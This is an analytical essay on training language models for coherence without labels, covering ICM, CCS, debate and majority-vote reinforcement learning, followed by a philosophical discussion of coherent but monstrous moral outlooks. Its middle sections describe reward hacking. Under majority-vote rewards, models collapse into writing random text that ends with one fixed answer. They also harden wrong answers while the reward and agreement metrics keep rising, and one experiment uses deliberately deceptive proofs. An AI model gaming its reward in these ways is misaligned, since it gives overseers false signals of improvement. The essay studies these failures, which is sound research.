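### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several label-free methods pursue roughly the same goal. Take *n* questions and one answer to each, *a₁* to *aₙ*. The coherence of this set of answers is

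$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Here *P* is the probability according to a pretrained model. The model rates the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. (With real language models, the order of the questions makes some difference, so this is an approximation.)

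Coherence also measures how briefly a set of answers can be described. An efficient code gives probable messages short codewords and improbable messages long ones, so a message with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A set of answers with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a coherence of −10 and takes about 10 bits. The most coherent set is therefore the one you could describe most briefly to somebody with the same pretrained model. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts that follow from one familiar principle may take very few bits, while the results of 10,000 coin tosses take 10,000 bits.

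Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with sauces for burgers and fries, but it also applies to moral questions. Suppose your sister has made you promise not to tell your parents about her drinking, and a colleague has separately told you in confidence that he is padding his expenses. The table shows invented probabilities that a model might give to each pair of answers.

| | Keep your colleague's secret | Report him | Urge him to confess |
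|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your sister's secret | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell your parents | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Urge her to tell them | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

If you ask only about your sister, the model's favorite answer is to tell your parents (36%). If you ask only about your colleague, its favorite is to report him (38%). Keeping the secret comes last both times, at 30%. Yet keeping both secrets is the most coherent pair, at 1.7 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for telling your parents and reporting your colleague. It wins because everyone who would keep one secret would keep the other, while the rest are divided. (With only two possible answers to each question, the most coherent pair could differ from the favorites on one question but not on both.)

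The coherent pair isn't obviously the better choice. If the model's probabilities are accurate, keeping both secrets is more likely than the separate favorites to be right about both cases (30% against 20%), but it gets fewer answers right on average (0.60 out of two against 0.74). Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of individual answers that are right, so a developer with no labels who trusted these probabilities should choose the separate favorites.

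### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

With a thousand questions, no program can compare every possible set of answers, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique in statistics. The program picks a question, shows the model its current answers to the other questions, has it answer the chosen question again, and repeats. Over a long run, the program visits each set of answers roughly in proportion to the set's probability. A setting can be adjusted to make it favor the most coherent sets more strongly.

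In a debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each revises its argument in response to the other. If they take turns, this is Gibbs sampling with two questions, why the claim is right and why it is wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore count debate as an exact case of their method. But this equivalence covers only the exchange of arguments, and many proposals for debate also include a judge. Even if each copy responds well to the other, their arguments don't settle which side is right.

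Bootstrapping does nearly the same thing. The model labels cases one at a time, with its earlier labels in the prompt. In its simplest form, this method draws a set of labels at random, with more coherent sets more likely, but doesn't search for the most coherent one.

ICM's score differs slightly from coherence because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose two eccentric answers predict each other perfectly but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring together. ICM would give them a perfect score, the same as keeping both secrets, while coherence would penalize them by 10 bits. The difference matters less with many questions, because a one-time penalty of 10 bits is small compared with the total. Some philosophers have had a related worry about reflective equilibrium, that beliefs which all support one another may be justified only in a circle.

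### How much accuracy can anyone guarantee?

The paper's guarantees are for a developer who has some labels. Suppose she has correct labels for *N* questions drawn at random, and chooses the set of answers that does best on agreement with those labels minus a penalty for incoherence. Let *L* be the number of bits it takes to describe the true answers. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of questions she gets right is at least

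$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 moral questions with 2,000 labels and *δ* = 0.05. The second column gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to each true answer, given the true answers before it.

| Bits needed for the truth | Average probability of each true answer | Guaranteed accuracy | Guarantee from a simpler argument |
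|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.3% | 54.6% | 96.4% |
| 497 | 96.6% | about 0% | 82.6% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | none | 65.2% |

A guarantee of 55% is poor for a model whose answers are already close to correct, and at 1,000 bits there is no guarantee.

The weakness comes partly from the proof. A textbook result in learning theory, often called an Occam bound, gives the last column. If all the labels are correct, the developer can simply take the most coherent set of answers that matches every one of them. A set that is wrong about a share *ε* of the questions has at most a (1 − *ε*)ᴺ chance of matching *N* random labels. Adding up these chances over all the possible sets, with a stricter standard for less coherent ones, gives an accuracy of at least

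$$1 - \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

By either calculation, the guarantee shrinks as the truth takes more bits to describe. Both calculations also assume that the developer can find the best set of answers and that she has correct labels for a random sample of the questions. That sample would have to include disputed moral questions, for which she has no correct labels.

A second theorem concerns which model should supply the probabilities. Let *Q* be any probability distribution over complete sets of answers, for instance one describing the process that produced the true answers. Leaving out a small correction, the accuracy is at least

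$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\alpha] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(1/\delta)}}\,\big(H[Q] + \mathrm{KL}[Q \,\|\, P]\big)$$

where *α* is the accuracy of a set drawn from *Q*, *H* measures how spread out *Q* is, and KL measures how far the model's distribution *P* is from *Q*. (The paper prints *H* with the opposite sign to the one its proof implies, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Only the KL term depends on *P*, so the best choice of *P* is the one closest to *Q*. Qiu and colleagues infer that developers should use a pretrained model, since it has learned from the largest sample.

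The theorem holds only when log₂(1/*δ*) is much larger than the number of bits in a typical set of answers. If that number is 100, log₂(1/*δ*) might be 1,000. With 2,000 labels, the second term is then 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero or less. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound doesn't show that a method works best in practice. They treat the theorem as a reason to use a pretrained model, not as proof that coherence beats other approaches.

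The inference has a bigger gap for ethics. A pretrained model approximates the process that produced human writing, but the theorem requires something close to the process that produced the true answers. The two processes nearly coincide for questions about capital cities, but whether they do for moral questions is what we want to find out.

### Doing without labels

ICM and similar methods have no labels to agree with, so these guarantees don't cover them. To explain why they work anyway, Qiu and colleagues start from a rule of probability:

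$$\log_2 P(\text{new} \mid \text{old}) + \log_2 P(\text{old}) = \log_2 P(\text{new}, \text{old})$$

If "old" is the fixed data the model has already learned from, then the answers most probable given that data are also the ones that fit best with it. On this view, the supervision happened during pretraining. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone gives nearly the same result as using labels and coherence together, provided there are roughly as many unlabeled questions as relevant training examples. Too many unlabeled questions can outweigh what the model learned from those examples.

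They present this as a conjecture and support it with a heuristic argument. Even if it is true, the "labels" from which a pretrained model learns about morality are whatever people happened to write. Some are wrong, and there may be very few on unusual topics.

### What the experiments found

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and solutions meant to be incorrect but convincing for groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time, but the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more. The small model could thus detect a pattern across solutions that it missed in single ones. However, the deceptive solutions were written on request, and the result may not carry over to ethics. False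 mathematics must contradict true mathematics somewhere, but it isn't clear that false ethics must contradict anything.

A second experiment applied Gibbs sampling to 100 grade-school mathematics problems with Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy on 200 other problems rose from about 30% to 38–40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on this benchmark with different prompts, so the method may only have brought out ability that the researchers' prompt did not.

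A third compared sources of probabilities, using eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. As the scoring models got larger, coherence tracked the chatbots' public ratings better with base models than with chat models. This fits the advice to use a pretrained model. But the ratings come from LMArena, where people vote for the replies they prefer, so they are a doubtful measure of truth.

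The last experiment, which Qiu and colleagues describe as lightly cherry-picked, resembles the example of the two secrets. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered twelve science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, it was answering all sixteen in the style of its answers to the emotional prompts. It called photosynthesis "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

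### Moving to the nearest coherent model

Mohri and colleagues' method needs no labels because its guarantee is weaker. The method projects a model onto the set of coherent models. This guarantees only that the model won't end up farther from an ideal model than it was before, and only if the ideal model also treats the questions as equivalent.

Suppose a model gives a 10% probability that slaughtering a pig for meat is wrong and a 90% probability that slaughtering a dog for meat is wrong. If a developer declares the two questions equivalent and measures closeness by squared error, the projection moves both probabilities to 50%. As in Sophie's case, this increases the total error if the developer is mistaken and only slaughtering the dog is wrong.

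Mohri and colleagues also prove that the projection still helps if the ideal model is only slightly incoherent relative to the size of the correction. With two questions and squared error, it helps as long as the ideal gap between the two probabilities is less than half the model's gap, here 40 percentage points. Someone could therefore accept the change as an improvement even if they think killing a dog is a little worse than killing a pig, but not if they think the difference is enormous.

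The guarantee weakens when a developer can work with only a sample of questions. The coherent model closest to the original on the sample may be farther from the ideal than the one she would have found with all the questions.

### Moral truths that people seldom write

Any method a developer uses starts from probabilities that the model learned from human writing. A moral truth that most writers reject will tend to be improbable and so take many bits to describe.

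Suppose for the sake of argument that killing animals for food is wrong, and that this bears on 500 of the 10,000 questions. If the model gives each correct verdict a probability of 20%, regardless of its other verdicts, those 500 verdicts take 1,161 bits to encode. The popular verdicts, at 80% each, take 161. A search for coherence would have to overcome that 1,000-bit difference to reach the truth.

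Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model already makes most such outcomes improbable. But they say the method may still settle on a coherent falsehood unless the true set of answers takes fewer bits to encode than the average set drawn from the model. The true answer doesn't have to be the model's most likely answer to every question. Even this condition seems too weak when there are no labels, because a search for the most coherent set will pass over a true set that is better than average if a false set is more coherent.

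A stronger reply is that human text contains the arguments by which people changed their minds, as well as the opinions they started with. Vegetarians have written a great deal, so a model with a few vegetarian verdicts in its prompt will assign a high probability to more of them. If the first verdict has a probability of 20% and each later one has a probability of 98% given those before it, encoding all 500 takes 17 bits. The popular view takes 15 bits if its first verdict has a probability of 80% and the later ones are equally predictable. But its later verdicts may well be less predictable, since they depend on distinctions between pigs and dogs and between farming and cruelty. If each has a probability of 97%, the popular view takes 22 bits, which is more than the vegetarian view.

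So training for consistency can favor an unpopular view if it is well known and more consistent than the alternatives. Writing out arguments can also help such a view. In Betz and Richardson's simulations, models that wrote out chains of inference reached conclusions they had rated improbable when asked directly. A model might likewise reject a moral claim at first but accept it after writing out an argument from premises that nearly everyone shares.

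Qiu and colleagues offer the defense of slavery as a historical example, saying that its incoherence came to light through "new, incoming observations", such as the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral claim, not an observation, and a defender of slavery could stay consistent by rejecting it. Abolitionists also relied on facts that many of their readers didn't know. People in Britain learned things from Olaudah Equiano's account of his enslavement, published in 1789, that they couldn't have worked out by making their existing beliefs more consistent. A model training on its own output receives no testimony of this kind.

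The reply also works better for moral corrections people have already made than for those still to come. Today's models are trained on abolitionist writing, but a model trained only on what most people wrote in 1700 would have had much less evidence against slavery to learn from. A model might still reach a moral truth that nobody has yet argued for by deriving it from premises that people already accept. If it can't, the unfamiliar verdicts won't help predict one another, and identifying the truth will take closer to 1,161 bits than 17.

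Repeated self-training could make rare views even harder to recover. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) notes that a model trained repeatedly on its own output, without outside feedback, can gradually lose the low-probability parts of what it originally learned. An argument that a handful of writers made and almost everyone dismissed would be among the first things lost. If those writers were right, the original pretrained model may be a better place to look for their correction than the more consistent model that replaced it.

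## How does training for consistency go wrong?

A method that rewards consistency can sort cases by the wrong concept, treat disputed opinions as settled facts, or teach a model to give the same answer to every question. Researchers found these failures by comparing the results with correct answers, which a developer working on disputed moral questions wouldn't have. Their experiments mostly concern mathematics, film reviews and political statements, so the claims below about moral judgment are inferences unless a study tested them.

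### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues based contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model share. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of dividing questions into two groups.

Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability *h* and the "No" version 1 − *h*. Its loss on every question is

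$$\big(h + (1-h) - 1\big)^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

Even a probe that tracked the truth perfectly could not achieve a lower loss. A second theorem covers less confident probes. For any probe, another exists with the same loss that gives whatever answers you like. This is roughly because swapping the "Yes" and "No" probabilities doesn't affect the loss, and you can swap them for some questions and not others.

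The theorems prove that bad probes exist, but they don't prove that CCS will find them. A real probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations, which may not encode how many letters a question has. The probe CCS finds therefore depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had the model Chinchilla read film reviews, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and similar methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were included. In many of 50 runs from different random starting points, CCS sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

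In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The methods tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as the researchers acknowledge.)

In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It showed her identifying the topics of several texts correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

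The example of Alice's dislike of capitalism shows better than the banana example how this training can go wrong in ethics. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups and cultures believe. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. More consistency rules would probably eliminate the banana probe, but they wouldn't eliminate a probe that gave a conservative Catholic's verdicts or one that gave a secular liberal's, because either could achieve as low a loss as a probe for moral truth.

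### Asked about facts, sorted by politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models, including CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapping. They didn't run internal coherence maximization (ICM), but earlier work had found that bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

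One task was to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a remark that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods' accuracy changed by at most 5 points, and when they changed its tense, by at most 2 points. They suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

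Another dataset contained political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched leaning better. On a set of online comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

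This is more worrying than ICM's failure to identify someone's preference for poems containing the word "sun". Nobody had told the model about that preference, but here the prompt explicitly named the concept. Evidently, describing the task doesn't guarantee that a method will use the description.

A search for "wrong" might likewise find tone, disgust or political association. Consider four people:

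- A woman cooks a deer that she hit with her car.
- An accountant rounds his clients' refunds down and keeps the difference.
- A man spends Saturday at a gun range.
- His sister spends it at a climate march.

Sorting by disgust would condemn the woman and clear the accountant. Sorting by political association would put the man and his sister in different groups, although both are spending a harmless afternoon. Either method could pass every negation check and give the same answers when someone rewords the question.

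No experiment shows that ICM sorts moral cases like this. But its high scores on everyday morality don't rule it out, because acts that annotators call clearly wrong usually sound bad too. In the informal run on dilemmas, ICM separated restraint from assertive action, which may be the same problem.

### When almost everything is permissible

Most everyday conduct is permissible, so a realistic collection of moral cases would probably contain few wrong acts. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a similarly lopsided set of ten-command computer sequences, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one (0.5 for random guessing).

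When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

Imbalance doesn't always cause trouble. CCS did clearly worse when every mathematics solution in the training set was correct, as you'd expect from the way it subtracts averages. But when every solution was incorrect, it did as well as on balanced data, or better. So even a developer who somehow knew the balance of her moral cases couldn't easily predict from it whether CCS would work.

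### As sure about politics as about arithmetic

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They wanted a method to give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middle scores to the political claims.

To measure this, write *G* for a method's scores on the mathematics and *P* for its scores on the political claims. Relative confidence is the share of the total variation that comes from differences within the mathematics:

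$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here *μ* is the average score for each set. The table shows the measure's value for four hypothetical methods. Each method gives +5 to correct solutions and −5 to incorrect ones, with equal numbers of the two.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
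| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +5, half −5 | 50% |
| All +20 | 11% |
| All +5 | 67% |

The first method behaves as the researchers wanted. The second assigns as much confidence to political claims as to arithmetic, and the third mainly separates political claims from mathematical ones. The fourth labels every political claim true, including claims that contradict each other, and still scores 67%, which shows a weakness in the measure.

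None of the real unsupervised methods reached a relative confidence of 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. CCS scored low partly because it separated the two subjects, like the third method in the table. Bootstrapping was closer to the second method. It marked the liberal answers correct and, according to Canavan and colleagues, treated political questions like ordinary factual ones.

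This is the closest thing to a direct test on moral questions, since many political claims are moral claims. Overconfidence could also do the most harm on political questions. A user who asked about gun control would get a partisan answer stated as confidently as the answer to a sum.

Middling scores aren't right for every moral claim, however, because a model should be confident that gratuitous torture is wrong. A probe did well on the mixed dataset when the researchers trained it with correct labels for the mathematics claims and a target probability of 0.5 for every political claim. But someone had to identify the uncertain claims. In ethics, that would mean deciding which questions are settled, and that decision is partly a moral judgment.

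### More probes, or a few easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would pick up the right concept. One version took a running vote and reversed any probe that disagreed with the others on more than half of the cases. The second remedy added labels from an easy task, either by training a probe on those labels and the CCS loss together, or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

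Both remedies sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable on any of the challenges. Combining probes based on principal components was the only approach that tracked factual correctness better than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, and it didn't solve the corresponding problem with online comments. A vote among probes will still track political leaning if politics is prominent in most of the directions the probes use.

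In ethics, the easy task could be a set of uncontroversial cases, such as those in ETHICS. These cases would probably rule out a probe for bananas, and they might rule out one for disgust if they included some unpleasant but harmless acts. They would do much less to rule out a probe for political outlook, because liberals and conservatives agree on such cases, for example that you shouldn't feed expired meat to your neighbor's dog.

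### Rewarding the majority answer

The failures so far concern how a method labels cases. Reinforcement learning adds another danger because the model can change its answers to get a higher score.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement as the reward. The model answers a question 64 times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

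This worked well in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, trained on questions from the AIME 2024 competition without seeing the answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On a broader set of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%.

This could work on AIME even though the majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time, because the rewards were right 92% of the time. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. A wrong answer that differed from the majority correctly got a reward of 0, even if the majority was also wrong.

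Most moral verdicts lack this protection. Suppose the majority answer is wrong, and write *m* for its share of the answers and *c* for the share that are correct. The reward is mistaken for both groups, so the share of correct rewards is

$$1 - m - c$$

If *m* is 17% and *c* is 10%, the reward is still correct for 73% of the answers. But if the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "not wrong", *m* and *c* add up to 1, so every mistaken verdict gets a reward and every correct one gets nothing.

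The results on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fit this account. Across the six main models, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points on GPQA, while it rose by 5.4 to 27.3 points on AIME. This is weak evidence that the number of possible answers matters, because the models may also have known too little science.

### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward with the same model but trained it for longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model matched the peak accuracy of one trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed.

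By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned nearly the maximum reward, because when every attempt ends in the same number, every attempt agrees with the majority. This behavior had been optimal under the training objective from the start, and the model learned it once doing so became easier than solving harder problems.

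Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with correct answers to 1% of the problems. Another was to train on the original model's majority answers and keep those answers fixed. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without labels by picking those where the model's answers agreed most often.

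In ethics, the equivalent of a single number might be "it depends on the circumstances". A model that gave this answer in every case would be consistent under any rewording. It would also pass the negation check, because answering "it depends" to both whether an act is wrong and whether it is permissible involves no contradiction. People might find the answer thoughtful. No one in these studies trained a model on moral questions this way, but the incentive would be the same.

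### Sharpening a slight preference

A model can also go wrong well before it collapses. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed what rewarding the majority does to a single question. If *p* is the majority answer's share, fully optimizing for one round changes its odds to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *β* is the weight that keeps the model close to where it started that round. Suppose *β* is 1, and 60% of a model's answers say you should tell your parents about your sister's drinking. After one round the share is 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but under the theorem's assumptions it heads for 100%. The model has learned nothing new about your sister, and an almost even split has become near certainty.

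*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof, and experimental results agree with it. For example, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

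The researchers compared five label-free rewards in training on thousands of problems, including majority voting and several measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding high probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. Accuracy fell more slowly with majority voting, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

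Small training sets were safer, as the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. In one test, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 problems, and the model still improved on other problems. This doesn't show that mistaken moral majorities are harmless, because the wrong answers became more firmly fixed, and improvement elsewhere presumably relies on the model's initial preferences being right on those other problems.

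Success also depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found that Qwen models improved with label-free rewards in mathematics and science, where their pretraining was strong, but not on puzzles about graphs. Llama models didn't improve in any of the three subjects, though one did after further training that included worked examples of reasoning. It isn't clear whether any current model's pretraining on moral questions is more like Qwen's in mathematics or Llama's.

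Several newer methods try to make the majority vote more trustworthy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased questions, and its accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models while ordinary majority voting's fell sharply. TTRL-Guard monitors the vote for disappearing correct answers and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

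Some questions also have more than one right answer. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to preserve several answers where an ordinary majority vote would reward only the most common one. This could matter for moral dilemmas where either choice is permissible, since rewarding the majority answer would train the model to always pick one. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes when label-free training works as an open question.

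### Failures that look like success

A developer without labels can watch the CCS loss, the number of contradictions, or the rate of agreement, but all of these can improve while the verdicts get worse. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed.

A developer could still notice a collapse that severe by reading the answers, or by measuring the model's drift from the original, which also rose sharply. Smaller failures are harder to see. He et al. suggest predicting how much a model would gain from training on correct answers by the step at which it collapses, a method they say needs no correct labels. But they define collapse by the accuracy of the rewards, which they measure against the true answers, so a developer working on disputed moral questions would need some other sign of collapse.

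The published results may even make the labeling methods look safer than they are. Farquhar et al. and Canavan et al. both used correct answers, which a developer without labels wouldn't have, to decide which of a probe's two groups to call "true".

Testing a method on questions with known answers can give false reassurance. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, for example, a developer who had labels only for the mathematics would have seen bootstrapping rank the solutions well and concluded that it worked.

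## Can a monstrous moral outlook be fully coherent?

A monstrous moral outlook can probably be fully coherent, although real examples may be very rare. Philosophers have described people whose values are appalling or bizarre but don't conflict with one another, and nobody has found an uncontroversial rule of consistency that excludes them all. The main disagreement is about whether such people are making a mistake.

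### The emperor and the hedonist

In 1999 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula thinks he has good reason to torture people for fun. He knows that torture hurts, which is why he enjoys it. None of his values condemns it, his plans serve his aims, and further thought wouldn't change his mind.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit had already described a man with a stranger attitude, known as Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If he has to choose between an agonizing operation on Tuesday and a mildly painful one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday, even though he knows the pain will be just as real then.

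Both men are a problem for constructivists, who think a person's own values determine which of that person's moral judgments are correct. Sharon Street defends a version called Humean constructivism. Hopster (2017) explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* that, on this view, a judgment about your reasons is correct if it would survive scrutiny from the rest of your values, given the facts. You can still be wrong, as when a diner who cares about endangered species orders bluefin tuna without knowing it is endangered. But Caligula has made no mistake of this kind.

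The argument against constructivism goes like this:

1. Someone could have fully coherent values, know all the relevant facts, and judge that he has good reason to torture people for fun.
2. If coherence and knowledge of the facts were enough to make such a judgment correct, his judgment would be correct.
3. His judgment is not correct.
4. So coherence and knowledge of the facts are not enough to make such a judgment correct.

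The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 2 only applies a general claim to one man. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1 or step 3. Kantians reject step 1 because they think Caligula must be contradicting himself somewhere. Humean constructivists accept that a coherent Caligula could exist but reject step 3. They say he has a reason to torture people, though almost nobody else does. Moral realists accept every step and conclude that constructivism is false.

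You don't have to be a realist to accept the argument. Gibbard, an expressivist, also denies that Caligula has a reason to torture anyone. For him, that denial expresses a commitment to norms that forbid torture whatever the torturer values.

### Does Caligula contradict himself?

Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, thinks that nobody can coherently value anything without valuing other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) outlines her argument. When Caligula decides to torture someone for fun, he treats this as worth doing. In Korsgaard's view, his goals get their value from his own capacity to choose for reasons, which she calls his humanity, so he must value his humanity. But his victims have the same capacity, so he must value theirs as well, and he can't do that while torturing them. She argues similarly that a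 Mafioso can't justify his conduct by universal principles, however loyal he is to his gang, and so falls short as a rational agent.

Critics object that the source of a thing's value needn't be valuable itself, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married. Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of acting for reasons, much as giving shelter is part of what makes something a house. This reply works only if valuing humanity is one of those principles. But a torturer who plans carefully, weighs his options and corrects his mistakes certainly seems to be acting for reasons.

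The step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's is also doubtful. Caligula could say that his humanity gives *him* a reason to protect himself, and that his victim's humanity gives *the victim* a reason to do the same. This treats them both alike without giving Caligula a reason to stop. Korsgaard also argues that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. But Caligula can understand why his victim wants to escape without sharing that aim.

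Michael Smith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it, and that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about any given situation. Leffler (2019) describes this sort of project as trying to extract moral reasons from theories about idealized agents. If Smith is right, a Caligula who still wants to torture people can't be fully rational. But Caligula is a proposed counterexample to the claim that fully rational people would agree, so Smith can't assume that claim to rule him out. He needs an independent reason to expect that rational reflection would change Caligula's desires.

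### A visitor from another planet

Street accepts that Caligula could exist. In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she calls people like him ideally coherent eccentrics and argues that we tend to imagine them inaccurately. We picture an ordinary man with one horrible value added, but an ordinary man would have friends, sympathies and a fear of prison, and some of his other values would condemn the horrible one. Hopster quotes her remark that an accurately imagined eccentric would look more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being.

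She applies this to Parfit's man by asking what happens when Tuesday arrives. Perhaps his attitude changes at midnight, and he then hates the pain as much as anyone would. In that case his attitudes on the two days conflict, and on Monday he might hide his telephone so that he can't cancel the operation the next morning.

Alternatively, he may stay indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this version Indy and imagines that an odd evolutionary history has made him detach from pain one day a week, as a monk might stay calm while walking on hot coals. Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule his operations then.

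Richard Chappell replies, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy is indifferent to pain that doesn't bother him, not to Tuesdays as such. That pain just happens to come on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain.

Chappell thinks a proper test requires a man whose pain feels the same every day and who cares about the date itself. Suppose this man can choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so he won't feel any special calm. Someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy does the same, he no longer seems reasonable, and if he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

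This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the case seem less strange, but it doesn't reveal a contradiction. The man can choose Tuesday, know exactly what will happen, and never regret his choice. Street could still say that he has reason to choose as he does, but she could no longer explain our discomfort by saying we had misunderstood his psychology.

A more careful description helps even less with Caligula than with another of Street's eccentrics, an ideally coherent woman with anorexia who values a trim figure more than staying alive. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street's suggestion that, after long talks with this woman, we might say "Go for it." Some people will find that hard to accept, but at least she is the one harmed by her choice. Caligula harms other people, who suffer just as much however well we understand him.

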